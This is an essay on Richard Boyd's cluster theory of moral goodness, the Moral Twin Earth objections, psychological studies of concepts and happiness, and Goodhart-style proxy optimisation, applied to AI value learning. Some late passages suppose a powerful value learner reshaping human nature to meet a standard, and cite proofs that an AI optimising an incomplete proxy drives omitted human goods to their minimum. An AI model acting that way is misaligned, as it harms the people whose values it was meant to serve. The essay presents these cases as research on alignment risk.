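Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. Buyers want economy, performance, handling, comfort and durability. These can conflict, but a designer who develops each in moderation can provide them all, and better engineering then allows more of each without losing the balance. Boyd's theory therefore gives a reason not to maximise one good at the expense of the others, but not a reason to stop at "good enough". Someone who accepted it would try to raise all the goods as far as the mechanisms that keep them together allow, and to improve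 those mechanisms.

### How "good" comes to refer to the cluster

Someone could accept that human goods cluster and still deny that the word "good" refers to the cluster. Boyd's answer relies on the causal theory of reference, which philosophers developed for names and words like "water". People talked about water for centuries without knowing that it is H₂O. According to the theory, the word referred to H₂O all along, because H₂O caused people to use it as they did.

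In Boyd's version, a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include recognising easy cases, passing on roughly true beliefs and deferring to experts. When they operate, the property "regulates" the use of the term, and Boyd argues that the cluster of human goods regulates "good" in this way. Evolution and ordinary psychology equip people to notice many of their own and others' needs, and views about what is good have changed as people learned more about those needs. Translators also rely on this connection when they identify another language's moral terms by looking for the words its speakers use to discuss human goods and harms.

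This leaves room for large errors. Newtonian physicists were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Boyd makes a similar point about the divine right of kings. The doctrine served kings and aristocrats, but it could persuade everyone else only because talk of rights was connected often enough with their real needs.

If Boyd is right, moral intuitions are trained judgements, like a physicist's feel for how a system will behave. They are evidence about goodness, but they can be wrong. Boyd thinks people usually make these judgements with the help of sympathy, which informs them about other people's well-being and makes them care about it. He allows that a nonhuman thinker could understand the same facts through a powerful theory of human psychology instead, and be entirely indifferent to them. A value learner could be like this, so teaching it what is good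 would not be enough to make it act well.

### When the goods conflict or the mechanisms fail

Boyd claims that the goods support each other only in moderation, and that the mechanisms help only to the extent that they are present. When some of the goods occur without the others, further facts may still settle whether the result is good. Boyd compares this to health, which he also considers a cluster. Medical research can sometimes establish which of two people is healthier, even when first impressions suggest otherwise, but it will not settle every comparison. Similarly, some moral questions look unanswerable only because the social facts are complicated or because class interests distort the inquiry.

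Other questions have no answer. Boyd expects this for a few real cases and for many of the contrived ones that philosophers discuss. He thinks a sharper definition would not help with these, just as it would not help with borderline cases of species. The precise way to treat such a case is to describe in detail how it resembles typical cases and how it differs from them.

Boyd uses the same idea to explain why rival moral theories mostly agree about real life. Suppose a theory scores a life by its friendship $F$ and its freedom $C$, with a weight of $w$ on friendship:

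$$V_w = wF + (1-w)C$$

A second theory uses a different weight, $v$. The two theories' scores for the same life then differ by

$$V_w - V_v = (w - v)(F - C)$$

Suppose one theory gives friendship a weight of 0.8 and freedom 0.2, and another reverses the weights. A life with 7 units of each good scores 7 on both theories, but a life with 10 units of friendship and no freedom scores 8 on the first and 2 on the second. In Boyd's view, real mechanisms keep the amounts of these goods similar enough that differences in weight rarely matter. When theorists disagree about imagined lives where the amounts differ widely, there is often no right answer.

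Boyd also describes how his theory could be false. Human nature might allow two or more stable ways of combining the goods, each of which neglects some of them to a degree that is unacceptable by present moral standards. People raised in each kind of community would feel most strongly the needs that their community emphasised, and attempts to combine the communities' best features would fail. Boyd says this would refute moral realism as people ordinarily understand it. "Good" would refer partly to one arrangement and partly to another, and speakers would have to say which they meant. A value learner that averaged the communities' judgements might aim at an arrangement that nobody could sustain.

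### Adams's objections

Boyd restated his theory in 2003 in a long response to the philosopher Robert Adams, who holds that things are excellent by resembling God. In *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good* (2003), Adams calls Boyd's view the most promising version of naturalist moral realism, which identifies goodness with something in the natural world, but gives several reasons for rejecting it.

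One objection is that the things people value are too diverse. Adams thinks human well-being could have the causal unity that Boyd needs, because almost everything in a person's life affects the rest of it. But people also value great books, heroic deeds and the complexity of an ecosystem, and these may be causally connected, but hardly enough to form a single cluster. The objection is compatible with human well-being being a cluster, but it suggests that a system that learned only about human well-being would miss some of what people care about.

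Adams also denies that moral value depends only on effects. He admires people who stand up for a good cause with no hope of success. A consequentialist can say that such people follow a practice that usually has good results, but Adams finds this much less inspiring than the thought that they are standing for the good. He expects people to keep facing situations they can't change, because even in an ideal society they would die, and each person would have little influence over political outcomes.

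Adams's most relevant objection for value learning is about reference. Boyd's 2003 version requires that a term's connection with a property help explain the successes of the practice that uses the term. Adams argues that although we may be able to identify the successes of chemistry without making moral judgements, we can't do this for moral practice, because somebody has to decide what counts as a morally successful solution to a practical problem. Suppose an anthropologist from another planet, with no moral commitments, found that the most spectacular achievement of human moral talk was the convenience of the ruling class. If causes alone determine what "good" refers to, Boyd might have to accept that this is what goodness is, whereas Adams would sooner give up moral realism.

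A value learner that studies people from outside is in much the same position as the anthropologist. Adams thinks that feelings such as love and admiration help determine what "good" refers to, so nothing can be the good if it would be crazy to expect people to love it. He reads Boyd as allowing that someone who found the property behind "good" repellent could accept that it was goodness and give up their commitment to it. Adams would conclude instead that the property was not goodness. So if people found a system's account of goodness repellent even after careful thought, Adams would count that as evidence that the system had identified the wrong thing.

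### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons published the best-known objection to Boyd's theory in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Putnam argued that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Visitors from Earth who learned the chemistry would stop arguing with the inhabitants about what water is made of.

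Freiman (2014) explains in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* that the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use words like "good" and "right" much as we do, to judge actions, reason about well-being and decide what to do. But they feel guilt more intensely than we do and sympathy less intensely. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that consequentialist properties regulate our moral terms, while properties from a theory based on duties regulate theirs. Suppose killing one innocent person would save five, and we call the killing right while they call it wrong. According to Boyd's theory, the two words refer to different properties, so both judgements could be true and there would be nothing to argue about. But there seems to be a real disagreement that would continue even after both sides learned what regulates their words.

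Some realists answer that the two communities only appear to disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who accept that there is no disagreement. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend their argument against an attempt to debunk the intuitions behind it. Adams's account of moral terms follows the same model as Boyd's, as Taylor (2016) notes in *Can Robert Adams Survive Moral Twin Earth?*, so it may face the objection too.

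Freiman offers a different realist theory, based on Aristotle. "Good" works like "big", whose standard depends on the noun that follows it. A big ant is smaller than a small elephant, and a soft, doughy cactus might make a good pillow without being a good cactus. A morally good person is good as a human being, and the characteristic functioning of human beings sets the standard. If humans and their twins function in roughly the same way, "good human being" refers to the same thing on both planets, so the two communities really disagree and at least one of them is wrong.

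Freiman accepts that the standard would differ if the twins were drastically different. He imagines rational beings more like worker ants, indifferent to their own lives and impartial between relatives and strangers. Impersonal benevolence would be part of what made such a being good. His reply therefore preserves real disagreement only among creatures that are sufficiently alike. It also depends on an account of how human beings characteristically function, which Freiman leaves to other Aristotelians.

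Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defends Boyd's own theory by pointing to its epistemic condition, which says that people who use "good" must be able to get closer to the truth about goodness over time. Suppose the two communities keep reasoning, free of bias and bad luck. If their views converge, Boyd can say that they were talking about the same property from the start. If not, at least one community must lack the starting beliefs or methods needed to learn about goodness, or must use the word for something else. It is then no longer clear that they mean the same thing, so the example is no longer a strong objection to Boyd. This is a good reply if reference requires the ability to learn, but Väyrynen does not try to settle whether it does.

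A newer version of the objection does not rely on disagreement between communities. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* starts with a person who moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without knowing it. On some causal theories, he ends up with two concepts that he expresses with the same word, "water". He might reason that there is water in the lake in front of him, that there was water in the lake he remembers, and therefore that both lakes contain water. His argument is invalid because "water" changes meaning halfway through, but he cannot discover this by reflection. The paper then describes someone in the same situation with the word "ought".

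A language model that learns "good" from the writing of many communities could have a similar problem. Combining the communities' judgements should help cancel out their errors if one cluster regulates the word everywhere, but would mix evidence about different things if different clusters regulate it in different places.

### Whether knowing the facts would settle what to do

Sharon Street argued in 2006 that another community's evaluative words could have picked out different properties than ours do. She added that no standard independent of everyone's evaluative attitudes makes one community's sense of "good" the right one. Timothy Williamson replies in *Good as Usual* (2025) that both communities could still be stating truths that do not depend on their minds, and that one community's distinction might be more natural, meaning it matches real divisions in the world more closely.

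Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, thinks this reply is correct but limited, and quotes Boyd in support. But the quotation comes from Boyd's discussion of what would follow if human goods lacked unity, and Boyd said that this lack of unity would refute moral realism as ordinarily understood. The reply therefore preserves moral truths that do not depend on opinion, but not the single shared subject that Boyd hoped moral reasoning was about.

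Clarke-Doane's own worry is that knowing what we ought to do would not settle what to do. Suppose someone knows everything about what they ought to do, and everything about what they "ought" to do in the Moral Twin Earth sense. The first requires killing one person to save five, and the second forbids it. They still have to decide which to follow. Learning which property the English word "ought" refers to would not help, and neither would learning that one property is more natural. To illustrate the second point, he borrows Matti Eklund's example of a community whose word "tasty" happens to track a chemical element in food, which would not show that the community had better taste.

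A realist could answer that knowing what one ought to do is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if "settling" is a factual relation, it also has a twin version, and one must still choose between the two. If it is a practical commitment, the realist has conceded that something besides a fact settles what to do. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) had already suggested a compromise that combines realism about moral judgements with expressivism about the last "ought" before action. Expressivism here is the view that this "ought" expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact.

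Designers of a value learner face this choice in practice, because they have to decide which property the system should pursue. They would still have to decide this even if they had a correct theory of what "good" refers to.

### What a value learner could rely on

If Boyd is right, a value learner should treat people's moral judgements as evidence and study human needs and the social mechanisms that help people meet them. It might sometimes have good reason to conclude that most people are wrong, as most people once were about slavery. But it should not expect an answer to every extreme case. Scott Alexander suggested that people who believe in independent moral facts can aim at those facts when ordinary concepts diverge. On Boyd's theory, they can do this only while enough of the cluster and its mechanisms remain.

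Adams's view gives more hope that there are facts about extreme cases, because his standard of goodness does not depend on any natural cluster. But he thinks people understand that standard imperfectly, so a system that learned from them would have reason to doubt its conclusions. If human nature sets the standard, as on Freiman's view, a powerful system might meet it by changing human nature. It could turn people into something like the worker ants, and the changed people would then count as good by the standard for their new kind. To object to this, people would have to judge the change by the standard for human beings as they are now.

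If moral realism is false, there may be no property of goodness for a system to discover beyond people's attitudes and practices. The concept can still give answers in some extreme cases, because someone can firmly oppose replacing humanity with blissful nervous tissue even though nobody has ever done it. But where people's attitudes conflict or they have none, an anti-realist would say that there is nothing further to find and people have to decide. Boyd would agree that some of these cases have no answer. He differs from the anti-realist mainly over cases where people's settled view conflicts with the evidence about human needs, since he can say that they are mistaken about what is good.

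Boyd acknowledges that his argument depends on optimistic empirical claims about how well human goods fit together. He thinks much of the opposition to moral realism rests on pessimism about the same facts, and that philosophers should examine the evidence for both views. Guzey's claim that meaning and positive emotion are negatively correlated would, if true, support the pessimists, although neither meaning nor positive emotion is on Boyd's list of needs.

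## Psychological and survey evidence on how people hold value concepts

Boyd's theory is about whether human goods cluster in the world. A system that learns values from people's judgements also depends on how those people hold value concepts, which is a separate matter. Health and friendship might support each other in every society even if people used "happy" to mean only pleasure. Psychologists have studied concepts like fruit and furniture in far more detail than happiness or fairness, so most of the relevant methods come from experiments on ordinary objects.

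### Family resemblance among fruit and furniture

According to the classical theory of concepts, everyone who has a concept knows a definition of it, at least implicitly. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected in 1953 that the things a word applies to may have only a family resemblance. Each shares features with some of the others, but few or no features are common to all.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested this idea on six common categories. They chose 20 items for each, from excellent examples to very doubtful ones. The vehicles ran from cars to elevators, and the weapons included guns, scissors and words. Each of 400 students saw one item from every category and had 90 seconds per item to write down its attributes, so 20 students described each item. If $n(a)$ is the number of items in the category that have attribute $a$, and $A(x)$ is the set of attributes credited to item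 $x$, then the family resemblance score of $x$ is

$$F(x) = \sum_{a \in A(x)} n(a)$$

An attribute that 15 items share adds 15 points to the score of each item that has it, and an attribute unique to one item adds one point. Rosch and Mervis compared these scores with other people's earlier ratings of how typical each item was.

| Category | Correlation between score and typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical items | Attributes common to the five least typical items |
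|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Four of the categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Even an attribute shared by every item could fail to define the category, because it could also apply to things outside it, as being eaten applies to both fruit and bread.

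Students who heard about the results tended to insist that the members of each category must have many features in common, even when they couldn't name any. The table suggests that this is because people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and those do share many features. Someone who pictures a contented millionaire when thinking about happiness may likewise conclude that pleasure, satisfaction and meaning all belong to it.

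These correlations cannot show that overlapping features cause an item to seem typical. Rosch and Mervis therefore also taught people artificial categories made of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn, and people recognised them faster and rated them as more typical.

Results like these led many psychologists to adopt prototype theory, which holds that a concept stores the features its members tend to have and applies to anything with enough of them. This is close to the definition of a cluster concept. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, describe a common measure of the match: the number of shared features minus the number that differ. Their example uses six features of birds, such as flying, singing and nesting in trees. A robin has all six and scores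 6, while a chicken has only one and scores 1 − 5 = −4. But people know that chickens are birds, so the score may be a better guide to how typical something is than to whether it belongs to the category.

### Better and worse odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated the typicality experiments with concepts that have exact definitions, including "odd number" and "even number". People still rated some members as better examples than others. For instance, they rated 8 as a better even number than 34, and they were quicker to confirm that 8 is even. In a third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They all said that a number is either even or not, but still rated some even numbers as better examples than others.

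Graded typicality ratings do not show that a concept is a cluster. Armstrong and colleagues discuss a dual theory in which a concept has a core that determines what belongs to it and a separate procedure for identifying examples quickly. For example, a grandmother is the mother of a parent, but people often recognise grandmothers by their grey hair. Laurence and Margolis reply that typicality ratings could still reflect a stored prototype, as long as nobody takes the prototype to imply that membership comes in degrees.

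The dual theory offers an alternative to the cluster view of values. "Fair" might have a core, such as giving people what they are owed, while taking turns and splitting things equally are only signs of it. When the signs didn't match the core, people would follow the core and could still decide what was fair. A system that had learned only the signs would misjudge these cases.

People do not always follow a concept's core definition, even when they know it. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) describes educated adults who classified 798 as odd, or denied that triangles with three unequal sides were triangles. Some made these mistakes without time pressure, even though they could state the full definition. A sizeable minority also believed that 400 is more even than 798. A system that learned "odd number" from such judgements would make the same mistakes on atypical numbers.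 Its designers could use the definition to correct those mistakes, but they could not do the same for fairness, which has no agreed definition.

Asking people whether items belong to a category gives better evidence about its boundaries than asking how typical the items are. In *Natural categories*, 30 students judged membership and 24 others rated typicality. The first group disagreed with each other about moderately typical items and sometimes changed their own answers in a later session. The researchers concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

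A concept can have a definition and still have a vague boundary. As Laurence and Margolis point out, a black cat is by definition a cat that is black, yet it can be unclear whether a very dark grey one counts. The evidence that furniture is a cluster concept therefore depends mostly on the lists of attributes, which contain almost nothing that all furniture shares. Testing a value concept such as fairness would require asking people to describe many examples of it, including doubtful ones, and checking whether anything applied to all of them.

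### Judging cases without stating a rule

Another argument for clusters is that even apparently easy words are hard to define. The usual definition of "bachelor", an unmarried adult man, covers the pope and a man who has lived with the same partner for thirty years and raised twelve children without marrying, yet it is odd to call either a bachelor. It is also unclear whether an unmarried elf would be one. Competent speakers can usually tell whether a use of the word is right, wrong or doubtful, but they can't write a rule that always matches their judgments. Philosophers have had the same trouble defining knowledge, beauty and causation.

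This gap between judging cases and stating rules is sometimes called the problem of conceptual richness, and lawmakers face it constantly. In 1949 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller invented a case about five explorers trapped in a cave without food. They throw dice to choose one of the group, and the others kill and eat him. After their rescue, the survivors stand trial under a law that imposes the death penalty on anyone who wilfully takes a life. Read literally, even this seemingly clear law would require executing the executioner. Since nobody reads it that way, everyone already interprets it in light of its purpose, and people disagree only about how far to go. Legislators often deal with this by writing words like "reasonable" into a law, which leaves the hard cases to a judge.

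These examples support learning values from people's judgements instead of from written rules. They are weaker evidence that the concepts are clusters, because people often follow rules they cannot state. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could explain the rule for ordering adjectives. Their judgements about what is "fair" could also follow a rule they cannot state.

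### Raccoons, skunks and hidden essences

People often assume that something hidden makes a thing a member of its category. In 1989 the psychologist Frank Keil told children and adults about an operation on a raccoon. In the version given in the textbook chapter *5.4 Knowledge*, somebody dyes the animal black with a white stripe and implants a sac of smelly material under its tail. Adults and older children said that it was still a raccoon, even though it now looked like a skunk. They did not treat artefacts this way. When Keil described a coffeepot that somebody had turned into a bird feeder, people agreed that it was now a bird feeder.

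*Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) reviews four decades of research on psychological essentialism, the belief that members of some categories share an underlying nature that makes them what they are. By the age of four or five, children deny that a porcupine can become a cactus, and they expect a rabbit raised by monkeys to prefer carrots to bananas. At about seven or eight, they also deny that a raccoon can become a skunk. Gelman describes the essence as a placeholder because people can believe in it without any idea of what it is.

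She also regards essentialism as a bias, and the species debate supports this view, since biologists have found no such essence in tigers or raccoons. So people can think of a real cluster as if it had an essence. If they think of happiness this way, they will expect a definite answer to whether someone on a bliss drug is "really" happy, even if the features of happiness have separated and none exists.

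It is uncertain whether they think of happiness this way, because the experiments Gelman reviews mostly concern animals, substances and groups of people. Essentialism about groups also depends on where children grow up. In Northern Ireland, children aged eight to ten attributed essences to Catholics and Protestants, but mainly if they attended religiously segregated schools. Belief in racial essences grew with age among children in Massachusetts but not in Hawai'i.

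Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, compared belief in essences with a psychological version of Boyd's account, in which people classify an animal by a system of connected causes. They gave 32 students stories about animals that changed. In one type of story, an animal that looks and acts like a hummingbird is exposed to toxic waste and comes to look and act like a bee, but its offspring are like hummingbirds. Someone who believes in a fixed, inherited essence should say it is still a hummingbird. Someone who classifies by connected causes could say it has become a bee, because such a large change in behaviour suggests its inner workings have changed too.

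All 32 students agreed about what the animals were before the contamination. Afterwards, 12 consistently said that the animals had changed category and 20 said that they had not. The average rating was 4.8 on a scale from 1 for the original category to 10 for the new one, mostly because it combined two groups with opposite views, not because people considered the animals to be roughly halfway between the two categories. A value learner that averaged people's judgements about a strange case could similarly adopt a view that almost nobody holds.

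The 20 students who had agreed about contamination disagreed about animals that changed naturally as they grew up. Nine classified such an animal by its young form throughout its life, and five by its adult form. Three said that it changed category, and the other three followed no single pattern. Some of the disagreement in both kinds of story must therefore have existed already, without affecting how these students classified ordinary animals.

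The results also depended on how the researchers asked. In the first experiment, each student both rated how typical an animal was and judged which category it belonged to, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. Hampton and colleagues then gave the same stories to 48 new students, who each answered only one kind of question. Of the 32 who judged category membership, only eight answered as if they believed in an essence. People's opinions about unfamiliar cases may therefore be much less settled than their opinions about familiar ones, and a survey about unfamiliar cases might partly measure the design of the questionnaire.

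### Whether "happy" includes a moral judgement

Psychologists who study happiness usually define it as frequent good feelings, few bad ones and satisfaction with life, but ordinary speakers may mean something more. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017) ran five studies of how people decide whether someone is happy. When two people had the same feelings and were equally satisfied with their lives, participants were less willing to call the less moral one happy. The effect also appeared when the participants were academic researchers. The studies also gave evidence against the explanation that participants believed in a just world, where bad people end up miserable.

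Happiness on this view has both psychological and moral features. In *The Good in Happiness*, Phillips proposes combining them: happiness consists in having positive psychological states when one ought to have them. This is more like a definition than a cluster, because it requires both the positive state and its appropriateness. Under this proposal, a torturer would not be happy however much he enjoyed his work.

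*Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* explains the results differently, arguing that people take extreme wickedness as a sign that someone is psychologically disturbed, and therefore doubt that the person is as content as the story claims. If so, morality is not part of what "happy" means, and participants are using one feature to guess at another, as people do with any cluster whose features usually occur together.

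The dispute illustrates a general problem for value learning. Suppose a system observes that people rarely call cruel people happy. Kindness could be part of the concept of happiness, or it could only be evidence of a healthy mind. Both possibilities predict the same judgements about ordinary people, but different judgements about someone who is cruel and known to be perfectly content. A researcher has to describe such a person, and get participants to accept the description, to tell the two possibilities apart.

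In experiments on the phrase "a good life," participants read about people who wronged outsiders in ways that their own society approved of, so the wrongdoing was less likely to suggest a disturbed mind. A large majority judged that bad character made a life much less good but had no effect on whether the person was happy or doing well. Ordinary people therefore seem to include both morality and well-being in a good life, and perhaps other things.

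This is fairly direct evidence that a value concept has several distinct features. It leaves open whether any of them is required, since some participants might consider decency essential. A stronger test would vary character, health, friendship and pleasure independently, and check whether enough of any three could make up for a lack of the fourth.

Sotgiu (2016), in *Conceptions of Happiness and Unhappiness among Italian Psychology Undergraduates*, asked students to list the most important things that made them happy and those that made them unhappy. The two lists had similar components, but some mattered more for one than for the other, so the students did not treat unhappiness as the exact opposite of happiness. Their answers are weaker evidence about the structure of the concept than Rosch and Mervis's lists, because something that makes a person happy need not be part of what happiness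 is.

### Countries in a different order

Surveys can show whether the features of happiness occur together. In the rankings that Scott Alexander cites in the Slate Star Codex essay, which date from about 2018, a different region leads on each of three measures: life evaluation, positive emotion and meaning. Australia does well on a fourth, the absence of depression.

Country rankings by life evaluation and positive emotion are compatible with the two mostly going together. In the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, which ranks countries by how people evaluate their lives, Finland came first and Costa Rica sixth. Costa Rica is close to the top on both measures, although Alexander uses it as an example of a country with plenty of positive emotion and little life satisfaction. Strongly correlated measures often have different top scorers, for mathematical reasons.

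Meaning fits this pattern less well. African countries rank highest on it, but many rank near the bottom on life evaluation, so the order is partly reversed, not just different at the top. This looks more like Guzey's claim that some features of happiness are negatively correlated, although Guzey was comparing meaning with positive emotion.

However, country averages can hide how two features are related among the people in each country. Suppose that in one country, one person scores 3 on life evaluation and 7 on meaning, and another scores 5 and 9. In a second country, one person scores 7 on life evaluation and 3 on meaning, and another scores 9 and 5. In each country, the person who rates their life higher also finds it more meaningful. But the first country averages 4 on life evaluation and 8 on meaning, while the second averages 8 and 4. A child who learned the word "happy" in either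 country would see the two features occur together, so normal conditions could hold within each country but not between them.

### One set of cases, several concepts

Alexander uses rankings of how people's lives differ to argue that their concepts differ too. He suggests that learning a word is like training a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. The easy cases from which a child learns "happy" fit a classifier based only on quality of life just as well as one based only on positive emotion. Which one the child learns may depend on small accidents early on.

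To illustrate the effect, Alexander draws two people's concepts of happiness as lines at slightly different angles through the same scatter of countries. Finland scores 5 and Costa Rica 4 on the first person's line, while Costa Rica scores 5 and Finland 4.5 on the second. Both people agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. Alexander says a line midway between the two would be correct only if both ingredients could be measured objectively and mattered equally.

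He also denies that the everyday concept is an average of its ingredients. He thinks people mix up the ingredients without noticing that they are different. This could explain why people have confident opinions about Finland and Costa Rica but can't say how much weight they give to satisfaction versus pleasant feelings.

Alexander doubts that the description "tails coming apart" extends to morality, because the best outcome under one moral system can be abominable under another, not merely second best. He therefore uses the map of San Francisco's train lines instead, which share track between Balboa Park and West Oakland and then separate.

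If moral systems disagree only at the extremes, some outcomes should be very good by every system's standard, though not the best by any. If the systems diverge like train lines, every outcome far along one line is terrible by the standard of another, and a compromise might have to stay near the shared track. Alexander supports the train map with examples of what moral theories imply and with his own reactions, not with measurements of other people's judgements.

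Alexander's own reactions suggest that the conflict can exist within one person. He describes his moral intuitions as an instruction to follow all the lines at once, which works until they separate, and then he finds both destinations repugnant. For example, he thinks utilitarianism works well as long as people are hard to create and destroy. If that became easy, utilitarians would have to choose between a version that favours creating as many people as possible and one that opposes creating any, and he finds both awful.

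One reader objected that this disgust must come from somewhere, so Alexander must have a real moral system. Another, gjm, replied that a strong immediate reaction differs from a considered moral judgement, since someone could be horrified by both outcomes and still, after careful thought, have no view about which was worse. If gjm is right, a system that learned from people's immediate reactions could learn what horrifies them without learning what they would choose.

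Few of the experiments could settle this, because they mostly ask about ordinary objects and recognisable lives. Hampton and colleagues' stories are an exception, but they concern animals that nobody has a moral stake in. Researchers could write similar stories that remove the familiar features of happiness or fairness one by one, and see whether people split into stable groups or change their answers with the wording. Even then, participants would be imagining a world they had never lived in, and people who grew up there might use the words differently.

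History may provide some of the missing evidence. Another reader of the essay argued that moral traditions have diverged mainly since about 1800, because technology created choices that earlier people never faced. Jesuits and Confucians could once meet in China and largely agree about what a prudent man was like, but their successors have to consider factory farming and machines that predict demand. Historians could test this by checking whether communities that agreed about a practice still agreed after a new technology changed it.

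## Mathematical results on selecting for correlated features

Features that are correlated in ordinary life may separate when a system selects very strongly for one of them. How far they separate depends on why they were correlated and on what else the system could have chosen. In simple models, the outcome ranges from a modest shortfall in the other features to losing them all.

### Two features correlated at 0.8

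Suppose friendship and pleasure both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. Among people whose friendship score is $x$, pleasure then averages

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pleasure} \mid \text{friendship} = x] = 0.8x$$

People who score 2 standard deviations above the mean in friendship score, on average, 1.6 above the mean in pleasure, and those who score 6 above in friendship score 4.8 above in pleasure. The gap between the two scores triples, from 0.4 to 1.2, but so does average pleasure. Individuals vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.6, so someone who scores 6 in friendship has almost no chance of below-average pleasure.

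This is why the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arms. In a population of a billion, the person with the most friendship scores about 6 for friendship and probably near 4.8 for pleasure. About 800 people score higher than that for pleasure. Under these assumptions, a system that picked the person with the most friendship would probably miss the person with the most pleasure, but it would still pick someone with far more pleasure than almost everyone else.

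A negative correlation would change this. If Guzey is right that meaning and positive emotion are negatively correlated, and the correlation is −0.3, then people at 6 on meaning average −1.8 on positive emotion.

The calculation also assumes that the straight-line relationship holds out to 6 standard deviations. Only about one person in a billion is that far from the mean, so no ordinary survey could test this. Finally, the calculation assumes that the system chooses among existing lives rather than creating new ones.

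### A shared budget

Suppose a learner has observed four lives, whose health, friendship and pleasure are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) and (4, 4, 4). The features are perfectly correlated because the four people had different amounts of time and money, and each person divided theirs equally among the three features. The first person had 3 units to spend and the fourth had 12.

A system that has 12 units to allocate and counts only health chooses (12, 0, 0). The smallest feature is now 0, down from 4 in the fourth life. Someone extrapolating from the data would have expected a life with 12 units of health to also have 12 units each of friendship and pleasure. But the features were correlated only because the budgets differed. When the budget is fixed, adding health leaves fewer units for friendship and pleasure.

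How bad this is depends on how the features combine. If only their sum matters, (12, 0, 0) is as good as (4, 4, 4). If a life is only as good as its smallest feature, (12, 0, 0) is the worst life possible. If each feature has diminishing returns and contributes its square root, the total is about 3.5 for (12, 0, 0), compared with 6 for (4, 4, 4).

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with a goal.

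- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some noise. Selecting high scores also selects lucky noise, so the goal falls short of the proxy. This happens with any inexact measure, although the goal still rises on average in their simple model.
- **Extremal.** Selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The learner may have fitted too simple a formula to limited data, or the relationship may really be different there, as the relationship between height and wind speed is above a certain layer of the atmosphere.
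- **Causal.** The optimiser's own action changes the relationship. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without any effect on learning.
- **Adversarial.** Other agents exploit the measure. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding them.

The friendship example is regressional. The budget example is both causal, because the system decides how to divide the budget, and extremal, because (12, 0, 0) is nothing like the lives in the data. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the types to occur together. They also describe a similar structure, in which a hidden common cause makes two quantities correlated, and the correlation disappears among cases where the cause has the same value. Here the budget is the common cause, and fixing it makes the correlation negative.

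A system that recommends one of a few existing options therefore mainly risks a regressional shortfall, while a system that can rearrange the world also risks the other kinds of failure. Repeated selection can also produce options that didn't exist at the start. Poultry breeders chose only among existing birds, but by doing so in every generation they produced birds unlike any that had lived before.

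### What happens to features the proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of the budget result. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and people's utility $U$ increases with each of them. Each attribute $k$ has a lowest possible level $b_k$. A cost function $C$ also increases with every attribute and limits which states are possible. Both $U$ and $C$ are continuous. The system's proxy increases with each of $J$ attributes, where $J < L$, and ignores the rest. The system changes the world gradually and gets as close as it can to the highest possible proxy score.

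Their first theorem says that if the world settles into a final state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k$$

The proof shows that the world cannot settle in a state where an omitted attribute is above its minimum. In such a state, the system could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

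None of these assumptions concerns past correlations, so the theorem applies even to features that have always gone together. But it assumes that cutting one attribute frees resources for another. On Boyd's account, human goods partly support each other, so a system that let people's friendships lapse might have more trouble maintaining their health. The theorem would not apply to such goods until some technology, such as the drug that supplies pleasure directly, allowed the system to produce one without the others.

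The second theorem gives the condition under which the result is bad for people. For any level of utility $u$, consider the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$. Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to make the set compact.

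They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If no attribute can go below zero, maximizing a proxy that is the sum of only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. In their simulations, which started with high diversity and well-being, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

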